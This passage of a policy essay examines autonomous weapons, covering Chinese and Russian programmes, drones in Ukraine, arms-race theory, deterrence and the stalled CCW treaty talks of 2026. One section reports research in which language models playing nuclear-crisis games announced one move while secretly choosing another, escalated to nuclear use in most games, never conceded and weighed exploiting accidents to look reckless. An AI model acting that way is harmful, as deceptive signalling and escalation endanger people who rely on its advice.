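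Some of the suppliers are new to defence work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* reports that companies declaring no state ownership won 764 AI-related contracts, and that two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* mentions requests for DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs, both commercial products. A count of China's military drones that included such purchases would be a poor measure of its autonomous weapons.

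Public displays are more dramatic evidence but harder to interpret. The Beijing parade also featured uncrewed ground vehicles and underwater drones, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. At the 2024 air show in Zhuhai, the state arms maker Norinco presented an AI-controlled brigade of armoured vehicles and drones, and another state company unveiled a 16-ton jet drone designed to release dozens of smaller ones in flight. Companies use air shows to sell weapons, so a display there does not prove that an army has them. Two American officials told The New York Times that China is developing the means for dozens of drones to coordinate attacks without human input. Much of what is publicly known about the Chinese programme is probably still in development.

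### Russia and the war in Ukraine

Russia's Lancet is the clearest case of a weapon moving from remote control towards autonomy while in use. It is a small drone that circles over an area and then dives into a target. At first a person piloted it. Later versions have some autonomous targeting features, and the two American officials said that Russia is building Lancets that can pick their own targets. Only a Lancet that searches for its own target is an autonomous weapon, and Ukrainian soldiers could not tell which version they were facing by looking at it.

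Ukraine was short of soldiers, money and shells, so it adapted cheap hobbyist racing drones to attack Russian positions. The New York Times reports that these drones eventually became more lethal than artillery, and that remote-controlled boats kept Russia's Black Sea fleet pinned down. But people steered most of these machines, and the newspaper says that only some of the racing drones gained autonomous capabilities. Counts of drones produced, or of casualties caused by drones, therefore include many weapons that are not autonomous.

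Autonomy matters most in the last part of an attack. The pilot of a racing drone watches video from its camera and steers by radio. Near the target, a jammer can drown out the signal, and the drone then usually misses. With AI guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. The software then follows the target from frame to frame and keeps steering towards it if the signal disappears.

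A hypothetical example shows when this is worth paying for. An army launches 100 drones that cost $500 each, and a drone with a working link has a 50% chance of hitting its target. If jammers cut 60 of the links, the other 40 drones score 20 hits, at $2,500 per hit. Guidance software adds $200 to the cost of each drone. If the software is as accurate as the pilot, all 100 drones have a 50% chance, and the 50 hits cost $1,400 each. But if the enemy can cut only 10 links, drones without the software score 45 hits at about $1,110 each, so adding it would raise the cost per hit. The software starts to lower that cost when jammers cut roughly 29 of the 100 links.

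So an army's demand for autonomy depends partly on how much its enemy jams. More jamming makes guidance more valuable, and more guidance makes jamming less useful, which encourages the other side to look for new defences. This can happen even if nobody involved wants machines that choose their own targets. Armies also have alternatives, such as drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which jamming cannot affect. And a drone that only guides itself to a marked target is far less autonomous than the ten drones near Bakhmut that attacked whatever they found in an area.

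The lessons have spread beyond the two armies. Ukraine recently began sharing battlefield data with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, and other firms so that their AI systems can learn from it. Marks, arguing for DAWG's budget, cited what he had seen in Ukraine and in the fighting with Iran. He complained that an enemy could attack a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone, which is an argument for buying cheap drones and better defences regardless of what weapons China parades.

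### Does this count as an arms race?

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that it did not. He took his definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, for whom an arms race requires:

- two or more countries whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time
- roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign and defence policies
- growth that comes from the military rivalry itself and not from unrelated domestic pressures.

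Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as much as 25. Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the condition about capabilities and policies. However, spending on military AI was far too small to count as an arms race. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget.

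The 2026 request would take the United States past Wallace's threshold only with the reconciliation package, which Rogers has all but ruled out. With the package, the Pentagon request totals $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than the previous budget and well beyond the threshold. Without it, the regular request is $1.15 trillion (DefenseScoop, 2026), an increase of about 9 per cent before inflation and less than that by Wallace's measure. The Senate Appropriations Committee calls its own draft the largest annual investment of its kind in American history in real terms, but also notes that it comes to 3.22 per cent of GDP, substantially below the Cold War average.

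AI weapons would make up little of that total either way. DAWG's full request is 3.6 per cent of the $1.5 trillion, and the Senate's $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems is about 0.6 per cent of its draft. The Senate's share is close to the 0.7 per cent that Scharre thought too small in 2021, though his figure covered AI research and the Senate's includes a lot of hardware with little AI in it.

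The other conditions are harder to test. Without reliable Chinese figures, outsiders cannot show that both countries' spending on these weapons is growing abnormally fast. The policies do look connected. Emelia Probasco of CSET found that China was trying to copy the Joint Fires Network, an American programme to link sensors and weapons around the world, and the Pentagon's reaction to the parade is evidence that the United States responds to China too. But both countries have other motives as well. Beijing's doubts about its officers, Anduril's wish for orders and the lessons of Ukraine would all encourage buying these weapons even without a race between the two.

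On the public evidence, the competition does not yet fit Wallace's definition of an arms race. It would come closer if Congress approved most of the money and better data from China showed a similar jump.

Horowitz rejects the label for a different reason. In an interview with The New York Times, he compared AI to electricity, which has uses almost everywhere, and pointed out that nobody speaks of an arms race over electricity. The comparison works well for software that sorts images or plans supplies, and perhaps for the system that helped American forces list targets in Iran. It works less well for Fury or the Lancet, weapons that a rival can count. Steam turbines were also a general technology, used in power stations and passenger liners, yet Britain and Germany raced to build battleships that ran on them. Even if "AI arms race" is a poor name for the whole competition, countries can still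 race to build one kind of weapon that uses AI.

Scharre makes a similar distinction between weapons and the wider economy. He thinks countries may well be racing to adopt AI across many industries, and expects the larger long-term advantages to come from civilian uses. He cites industrialisation as a precedent. From 1830 to 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia, and military power followed. On this view, getting the technology working in factories and armed forces matters more than inventing it first. Replicator's troubles and the Chinese army's many small trials fit a competition over adoption better than a contest over stockpiles. A rule on one combat use would leave most of that competition alone, although it might still affect orders for particular weapons.

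Scharre prefers to call the military side of the competition a security dilemma. He also allows for an arms race in the biologists' sense, in which predators and prey evolve against each other with no lasting gain for either. The contest between jamming and guidance in Ukraine resembles that pattern, and so does a contest over reaction times. Neither requires a large budget, so a government looking only at spending could miss a competition that left both sides worse off.

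### Weapons that go into service too early

Calling the competition an arms race may affect safety. Scharre warns that governments that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing to field AI systems first, and he advises them not to talk of an "AI arms race" at all. American officials have not taken the advice. Hegseth told the armed forces in January to "accelerate like hell" on AI, and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, promised in March to "win the A.I. race". The spiral of untested weapons that Shanahan fears depends on what each side believes about the other, and even mistaken beliefs can lead to rushed decisions.

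Scharre's main example of a rushed programme is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose rotors tilt so it can land like a helicopter. One known danger was vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of the 103 tests planned for it. Vortex ring state caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. Four crashes during development killed 30 people in all, but the aircraft still went into service.

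Machine-learning systems can fail in ways that older test methods were not designed to catch. In 2019 the RAND Corporation judged the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications would perform safely. Armed forces also tolerate more accidents than most employers. Accidents caused nearly 32 per cent of American military deaths between 2006 and 2020, and most of those outside war happened in the United States.

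Even a slow bureaucracy can start production before testing is finished. The F-35 took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight, a decision the Pentagon's chief buyer later called "acquisition malpractice". Fury's schedule is less extreme. The aircraft first flew at the end of October 2025, and Anduril started production less than five months later, about three months before the Air Force awarded the production contract. Overlapping testing and production makes faults more expensive to fix, but it doesn't mean that anyone skipped a test. The Wall Street Journal exposed a string of drone test failures in September 2025 (DroneXL, 2026), but those failures at least came to light in trials. Russia is using the war to test and refine its drones, so some of their failures happen in places where people live.

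Commanders have their own reason to insist on testing, because an unreliable weapon endangers the troops who use it. But some of the pressure to skip tests has nothing to do with a rival. The V-22's programme manager blamed the missing tests on a funding deadline, which an agreement with Moscow would not have moved. DAWG's officers now have a similar problem. Marks expressed worry in September that the programme would lose momentum without new money, and officers in that position have an incentive to show results before the next budget.

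## Do autonomous weapons make deterrence more or less reliable?

The governments buying these weapons expect them to prevent a war. To do that, the weapons must look convincing in peacetime and must not start a war by mistake during a crisis. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) sees a great deal of hype on the subject. She argues that different kinds of military AI, including drones, hacking tools and software for analysing intelligence, may affect deterrence differently. Even a single property, such as speed, can both strengthen a threat and make a crisis harder to stop.

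### Defences that survive a first strike

The clearest benefit of autonomous weapons is better denial. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues, as Luckey does, that defending Taiwan requires autonomous weapons that can work despite jamming.

Large numbers of cheap drones are also hard to destroy in a surprise attack. Suppose an island depends on ten warships in two harbours, so missiles that wreck both harbours leave it defenceless. If it spends the same money on 2,000 drones in 200 sheds, an attack that destroys half the sheds leaves 1,000 drones. The attacker gains less by striking first, and the defender has less reason to launch everything at the first alarm, so crisis stability improves. Such a force may be fairly cheap to maintain. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a RAND report which suggests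 that armies could store robotic weapons for years, as they do missiles, and test them only occasionally.

Much depends on the drones' range. A drone with a range of 50 kilometres, launched from Taiwan, could attack a landing force but not reach the Chinese mainland. One with a range of 1,000 kilometres could attack the invasion ports before the fleet sailed, and Chinese commanders who feared this would have a reason to hit the drone sheds first.

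### Speed and the "flash war"

A flash war is a war, or an escalation of one, that automated systems cause by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. The name alludes to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour as trading programs reacted to one another.

Suppose two navies let their drones return fire automatically. Each side replies in two seconds, and each reply is 20 per cent heavier than the attack before it. An officer who needs 30 seconds to understand and stop the exchange will do so after 15 replies, when the fire is about 15 times as heavy as at the start. If each reply were 20 per cent lighter, the exchange would have almost died out by then.

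In this example, the rule for returning fire determines whether the exchange grows, and speed determines how far it grows before anyone can stop it. Phalanx guns react faster than any crew, yet two ships armed with them could pass each other safely because each gun fires only at objects rushing towards its own ship. In a December 2020 analysis, Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation likewise considered automatic air defences less worrying than fast offensive systems, especially if a person can step in. But even a defensive system can mistake an airliner for an attacker.

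Nobody knows how two real systems would interact, because each side hides its software from the other. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) predicts that opposing military AI systems will probably first interact in a live confrontation.

The article treats wars that people start in haste as the greater risk. Hypersonic weapons that use AI to manoeuvre around sensors can get much closer to their targets before anyone detects them. A government that once had 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and choose a response might have fewer than ten. Leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the early days and later discarded them. AI could save some time by analysing sensor data faster, but this would help only if leaders used the extra minutes to think.

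### Signals of restraint

A deterrent threat includes a promise not to punish a state that holds back. Lonergan points out that autonomy can strengthen the threat but weaken the promise. If a machine will strike automatically, nobody can lose their nerve, so the rival has more reason to believe the threat. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible in this way. But if nobody can call the machine back, or the rival doubts that anyone can, the rival may see no point in backing down.

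Machines would probably also be worse than people at understanding the signals deterrence relies on, particularly signals of de-escalation, according to *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by RAND, the American research organisation. Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argued the same year that decision-support systems would be fundamentally destabilising because they replace human empathy and intuition.

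In an interview with Rodriguez, Scharre raised the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and he correctly judged the report a false alarm. A programmer could turn that reasoning into a rule, but only if they had anticipated the situation. People also have weaknesses that a missile-defence program lacks, such as anger and a desire for revenge.

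Players in a wargame that RAND ran for its study signalled how determined they were by switching their systems to different autonomous settings. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the game, American and Japanese warships exercised near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences fully autonomous, and China only watched. In real life, a rival could not see the setting and would have little reason to trust an announcement.

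### When nobody is on board

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The incidents also differed in other ways, so Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, designed a wargame that varied only whether the aircraft had a crew.

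He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. In every game the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft that carried no weapons over a neighbouring American ally. Four teams learned that it was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that the four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan.

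None of the drone teams recommended a military strike. They preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, a show of force or fighter escorts for later flights, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that had lost a crew recommended strikes. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams choosing strikes were the three that had lost a crew. An MC-12 also costs about four times as much as a Predator, but the teams that lost one talked about the crew and never mentioned the aircraft's cost.

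Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario. On average, they too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

These experiments concern remotely piloted drones. They are good evidence about how Americans react to losing a machine, but they provide no evidence about machines that choose their own targets. The games also had no opposing team to respond to the players' moves, so they cannot show whether a mild response would have ended the crisis.

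Expecting a mild response may encourage the other side to attack. Lin-Greenberg demonstrated this in another wargame. In a talk reported in the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, he said that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense. Whether that is safer overall depends on the size of each effect. Suppose crewed aircraft are involved in two incidents a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of escalating, for an average of 0.2 escalations a year. If drones reduce the chance to 2 per cent, they are safer as long as they cause fewer than ten incidents a year. Repeated losses may also change how a country responds, particularly if it has few drones to spare.

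Some threats are also weaker when a country doesn't mind losing its machines. Drones could not have replaced the soldiers in the West Berlin garrison that Schelling described, because losing drones would probably not have drawn the United States into a war. RAND concluded from its wargame that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, though it also thought that replacing people with machines might not make a commitment to an ally look weaker.

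### A blockade that only software understood

RAND's game imagined a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies all used large numbers of autonomous systems. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the game, a Chinese AI system directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port after the exercises near the Senkakus. The American players could not understand the purpose of the blockade, and it failed.

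China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down uncrewed ones. The allies judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the conflict. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

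RAND found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its game, meaning that one side acted deliberately but did not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. The Foundation puts more weight on the allies' failure to understand why the Chinese software acted as it did, and on the possibility that China thought sinking a ship without a crew carried little risk. Lin-Greenberg's teams showed restraint after losing one drone, but in RAND's game the attacks on machines continued until one side responded by killing people.

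The two sides had automated different things. Japan and the United States mostly left decisions to people and sent machines to fight, while China let machines make many decisions but still put crews at risk. RAND judged the allied combination less likely to escalate because people had time to think and fewer deaths to avenge. But it also left the allies reacting to China's moves. An army that keeps people in charge may therefore be at a military disadvantage if its rival does not, but a rule binding both would remove much of that disadvantage.

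One game cannot establish this. The sides differed in who made decisions, who was at risk and what they were trying to achieve, so the game cannot show which difference mattered. A better test would give each side every combination of these in turn and repeat the game with new players.

### Could swarms find hidden missiles?

Nuclear deterrence depends on the expectation that enough weapons will survive an attack to strike back. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND worried AI could undermine this expectation. Software that combined data from many sensors might persuade a state that a rival could find its missiles, and the state might then take drastic steps to protect them. Lawfare reports a bolder claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could locate an enemy's nuclear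 weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

Destroying nearly all of a nuclear force is much easier than destroying all of it. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and a swarm has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five launchers survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.6 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, at least one would survive about 63 per cent of the time. But the chances are not always independent, because a break-in to the command network might disable every launcher at once.

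The country can also use AI to hide its launchers. Edward Geist, whose argument Lonergan summarises, calls AI a potential "fog of war machine". He expects it to improve deception, which could preserve nuclear deterrence by denying the attacker a clear picture. For example, if the 100 launchers move among 900 convincing autonomous decoys and the attacker can destroy 500 objects, about 50 launchers survive.

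The arithmetic protects crisis stability only if leaders believe it. AI Frontiers compares today's confidence in attack with the belief in striking first before 1914. Railways and fast-firing artillery turned out to favour the defence, but by then the belief had helped to hurry Europe into war. A government that wrongly believes its missiles are vulnerable may put them on higher alert, which can alarm its rival.

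### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Payne, who works at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

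At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one aimed at a military target, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that destroys cities. The models differed considerably:

| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
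| Reached the level of strategic threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row covers three cases, and a model deliberately chose all-out war in only one. The other two, both GPT-5.2's, happened because Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one to simulate an accident. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident, as might happen if an autonomous weapon malfunctioned in a real crisis. Some models then considered using the misunderstanding to appear more reckless than they were.

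Nuclear threats usually failed, with opponents stepping down after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. Time limits seemed to matter a great deal for GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

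The game's rules help explain the violence. Each turn, the player who chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A player with a large enough lead won outright; otherwise, the player ahead at the end won. A player who conceded therefore lost territory unless the other side conceded at least as much. Threats against cities earned their full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see the numerical values of their options, but they could see how territory changed each turn. Two of the three all-out wars came from a scenario whose instructions read, "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction."

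League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result with a different game. Their AI players wrote their own moves and, at first, set their own aims. Two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war, and did so again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players turned to nuclear attacks only when League and Dawson told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version just a few times and had changed both the goals and the format of the moves from Payne's design, so they don't claim to know which change mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, varying the two separately.

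Models learn mostly from public writing, which may be partly responsible too. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) notes that books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve at length but include comparatively little on how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and keep much of their doubt private.

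Panda and Reddie conclude that games between language models provide data about language models, not about human leaders. A model has no family or career to lose. Human players in a wargame do not face real consequences either, but they bring professional experience, and researchers can question them afterwards. Payne himself says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and according to AI Frontiers, a head of government is unlikely to follow a machine's advice against their own judgement.

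His results matter more for decision-support systems. Software that recommends restraint in one test may recommend a nuclear strike when someone adds a deadline or a goal. An armed force that tested it only in slow, open-ended crises could badly misjudge how it would behave.

### Deterring superintelligence by sabotage

Deterrence might also apply to the development of AI itself. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They call this "mutually assured AI malfunction", after mutually assured destruction. They fear that without such deterrence, a state might attack a rival to prevent it from gaining an overwhelming advantage.

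Lonergan's main objection is that the benefit of success, in the inequality at the beginning, would be enormous. Suppose a state values superintelligence at 1,000 and thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of building it, for an expected gain of 300. A 90 per cent chance of suffering damage worth 200 makes an expected loss of only 180, so the state goes ahead. Sabotage could deter better through denial, by making success less likely. If it also cut the chance of success to 10 per cent, the expected gain would fall to 100, below the expected loss, and the threat would work. Lonergan accepts that credible threats to data centres, their power supply or access to advanced chips might influence a rival.

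Such threats still require a line that both sides can recognise. Lonergan doubts that anyone can specify the signs that a rival is about to reach superintelligence, or that there would be one clear moment when it did. Even if the rival built the system, its army would not automatically be able to use it. A state might strike too early and start the war it hoped to prevent, or wait for certainty and act too late.

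She thinks deterring particular uses of military AI in particular situations is more realistic. She compares this to hacking, where major powers have struggled to deter malicious activity in general but have had more success with specific attacks. The powers would still need to agree on what counts as a deliberate violation, which is hard to judge when neither side can see why the other's software acted as it did.

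## Why has no general treaty been agreed?

Threats and treaties are two ways to keep a rival from using AI dangerously in war. Governments have spent more than ten years discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons under the UN convention on conventional weapons (CCW). On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the convention's 128 parties gave themselves two more years to write "an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

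### From 2021 to the expert group's text

The CCW dates from 1980. States add protocols to it, each with rules for one category of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. There are five so far, the newest adopted in 2003. Campaigners and many governments want a sixth, on autonomous weapons.

A majority wanted to open negotiations at the previous review conference, in December 2021. Human Rights Watch (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. Russia and the United States preferred a code of conduct, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. In 2023 the parties settled on a smaller task. A group of experts open to all of them would formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the kind of instrument, and would report in 2026 (UN, 2025).

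The group finished on 5 September 2026 with a weaker text than many members wanted. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported passages. The final version does not mention ethics or whether a system is predictable, reliable or explainable. It also covers only humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which does not apply to police or border guards in peacetime. The most important change for the arms race was the removal of references to design and development, and most of what remains concerns how states use autonomous weapons, not which ones they build.

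### Two tiers, both with rules on use

Much of the drafting followed a two-tier approach, in which a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* credits the CCW with helping states agree on this approach, but not on how to start negotiating.

Both tiers restrict use. The prohibitions in the December 2025 draft included one on attacking civilians with autonomous weapons. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference papers, explains that the regulations in the September text also concern use. Under these regulations, states should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and be able to stop them where feasible. As in the December draft, they should also put suitable limits on target types, duration and area. A proposal to restrict particular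 combat uses would therefore make part of the Geneva text more exact rather than compete with it.

The text gives no figures, so armies could set very different limits and each say that its own were suitable. For example, one army might let a weapon search 50 square kilometres of desert for two hours but only one square kilometre of a town for five minutes, while another might allow two hours in both places.

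The September text also excludes attacks in which a person chooses the specific target and the timing. It presumably would not cover the lost-link drone if the operator had already marked the target.

The prohibitions are the weaker tier. According to the Red Cross, as summarised by 日本時事新聞, the experts could not agree on what to ban and mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law. A ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict was dropped despite wide support. A ban on weapons that target people, which the Red Cross also wants, is still undecided.

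### The Seventh Review Conference

Three proposals for the next stage were circulating before the conference. One came from the United States and another from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The third was a compromise from Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on the subject.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
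|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference almost failed to discuss any of them. A week earlier, two other CCW meetings had ended without adopting an agenda, because Russia wanted to let observer organisations speak only at the end of the day. Løvold (2026) says in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia was aiming at the European Union, which had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia raised the issue again when the conference opened. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and discussed autonomous weapons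 informally instead.

Schialer's plan had majority support early in the week. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the wording then changed. By Friday afternoon the draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled many delegates. This became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

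The expert group will start work on 1 March 2027 and is due to recommend in 2028 whether the parties should adopt its text as a binding protocol. The recommendation requires consensus, so a state that opposes a protocol can block it again.

Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. There has been some progress, because the experts must now write a text, whereas their last task was to list its elements. But to get this change, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol", with no promise that it will be restored in 2028.

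### Who supported a binding treaty, and who opposed it

The number of supporters depends on what counts as support. In September Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority. Midway through the conference the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98, but Jurist notes that this includes states that were merely open to the idea. On 29 October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", with five against and nine abstaining. The resolution doesn't require the instrument to be binding, so a government could vote for it and still want voluntary guidelines.

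Some reports of the November outcome mainly blame Russia, and others name the United States first. Both countries opposed a binding treaty, but in different ways.

The United States wants a non-binding instrument. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that states could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. It did not support Russia on everything, and criticised the conditions Moscow wanted to impose on observers.

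**Russia** says that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. This went further than opposing a treaty, since by the last night the text under discussion no longer promised one.

**China** abstained on 29 October. In 2018 it told the CCW that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But it defined them very narrowly, requiring among other things that a weapon be impossible to switch off once launched and able to learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, calls the Chinese position strategically ambiguous.

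**Israel** voted against the resolution, as did Russia, the United States, Belarus and North Korea. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Israel also resisted binding rules in Geneva, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*). None of those other four voted against the resolution.

**India's** position is less clear. It helped to stop negotiations in 2021, and in 2023 it voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which mainly asked for a report on states' views. (The United States voted for the resolution.) India was not among the five opponents in October 2026, and the diplomats did not name it. But India may still dislike the idea of a treaty and be keeping quiet while Russia blocks one.

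European governments were divided too. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven states asking for a protocol within a year.

### The veto

The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a text by objecting. If each party had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that none objected would be 0.99^128, or about 28 per cent. The same text would almost certainly pass a majority vote. Real governments don't decide independently, but the example shows why a text that nearly every party accepts can still fail.

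The rule also leads the majority to ask for less. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the final hours because, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, they feared leaving with nothing. Russia had less to fear, since a conference that ended without agreement would have put no new limits on its weapons programmes.

States may have a partial way around this. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of the parties call another conference to consider a new protocol. The 70 states that Human Rights Watch counted would be enough. But that conference would have to agree on how to make its own decisions. If it followed the CCW's practice of deciding by consensus, Russia could block the protocol there.

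A state may go to such trouble to stop a protocol it need not join because a treaty can also put pressure on states outside it. Campaigners would cite it, allies might refuse to take part in operations that broke it, and companies might avoid related work. Russia's conduct is unclear evidence of what it expected from a treaty, because it had a separate quarrel with the European Union. The American effort is better evidence, because the United States opposed binding rules while objecting to Russia's disruption.

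### The case for a universal treaty

Supporters hope a treaty would stigmatize autonomous weapons. They often cite the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before anyone had used the weapons in war. Autonomous weapons are already in use, so a treaty would have to discredit something that armies value.

A more practical benefit of a treaty would be clearer law. Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm. Those duties fall on states and people. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, told Reuters (2026) that some governments see gaps when a machine selects the target. For example, an officer might release a weapon to search for tanks for an hour, and a bus full of refugees might drive into the area after 50 minutes. Existing law doesn't specify how long the officer can rely on the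 original judgement. A treaty could set a limit, so armies that wanted to obey the law would know what to build and how to train.

The states outside the race have the most to gain from a treaty. A country with no drone industry and few air defences would give up little by signing, and it could face these weapons in any war with a stronger neighbour. But the treaty would protect it only if the neighbour also signed, or at least worried about its own reputation. Japan made a similar argument in 2024, when its government called for "effective rules" instead of binding provisions and stressed that the states with advanced technology must take part. Among Japan's neighbours, Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution and China abstained, so a protocol might bind Japan but none of those three.

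### The case against

Opponents of a treaty have long complained that nobody can define an autonomous weapon. That complaint is somewhat weaker since the United States and Russia accepted a description of one in September. The description is loose, as Aurel Sari has argued, but voluntary guidelines would have to use the same words, so its vagueness is a reason to improve the drafting, not to prefer guidelines to a treaty.

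The doubt about compliance is more serious. A state could sign a ban and keep the forbidden mode in its software, ready to switch on in a war. The repeated game described earlier suggests that a broad ban is especially vulnerable to this. Guidelines are no easier to check, but a state that ignored them would break no legal promise, and its rivals would have been less likely to rely on its compliance.

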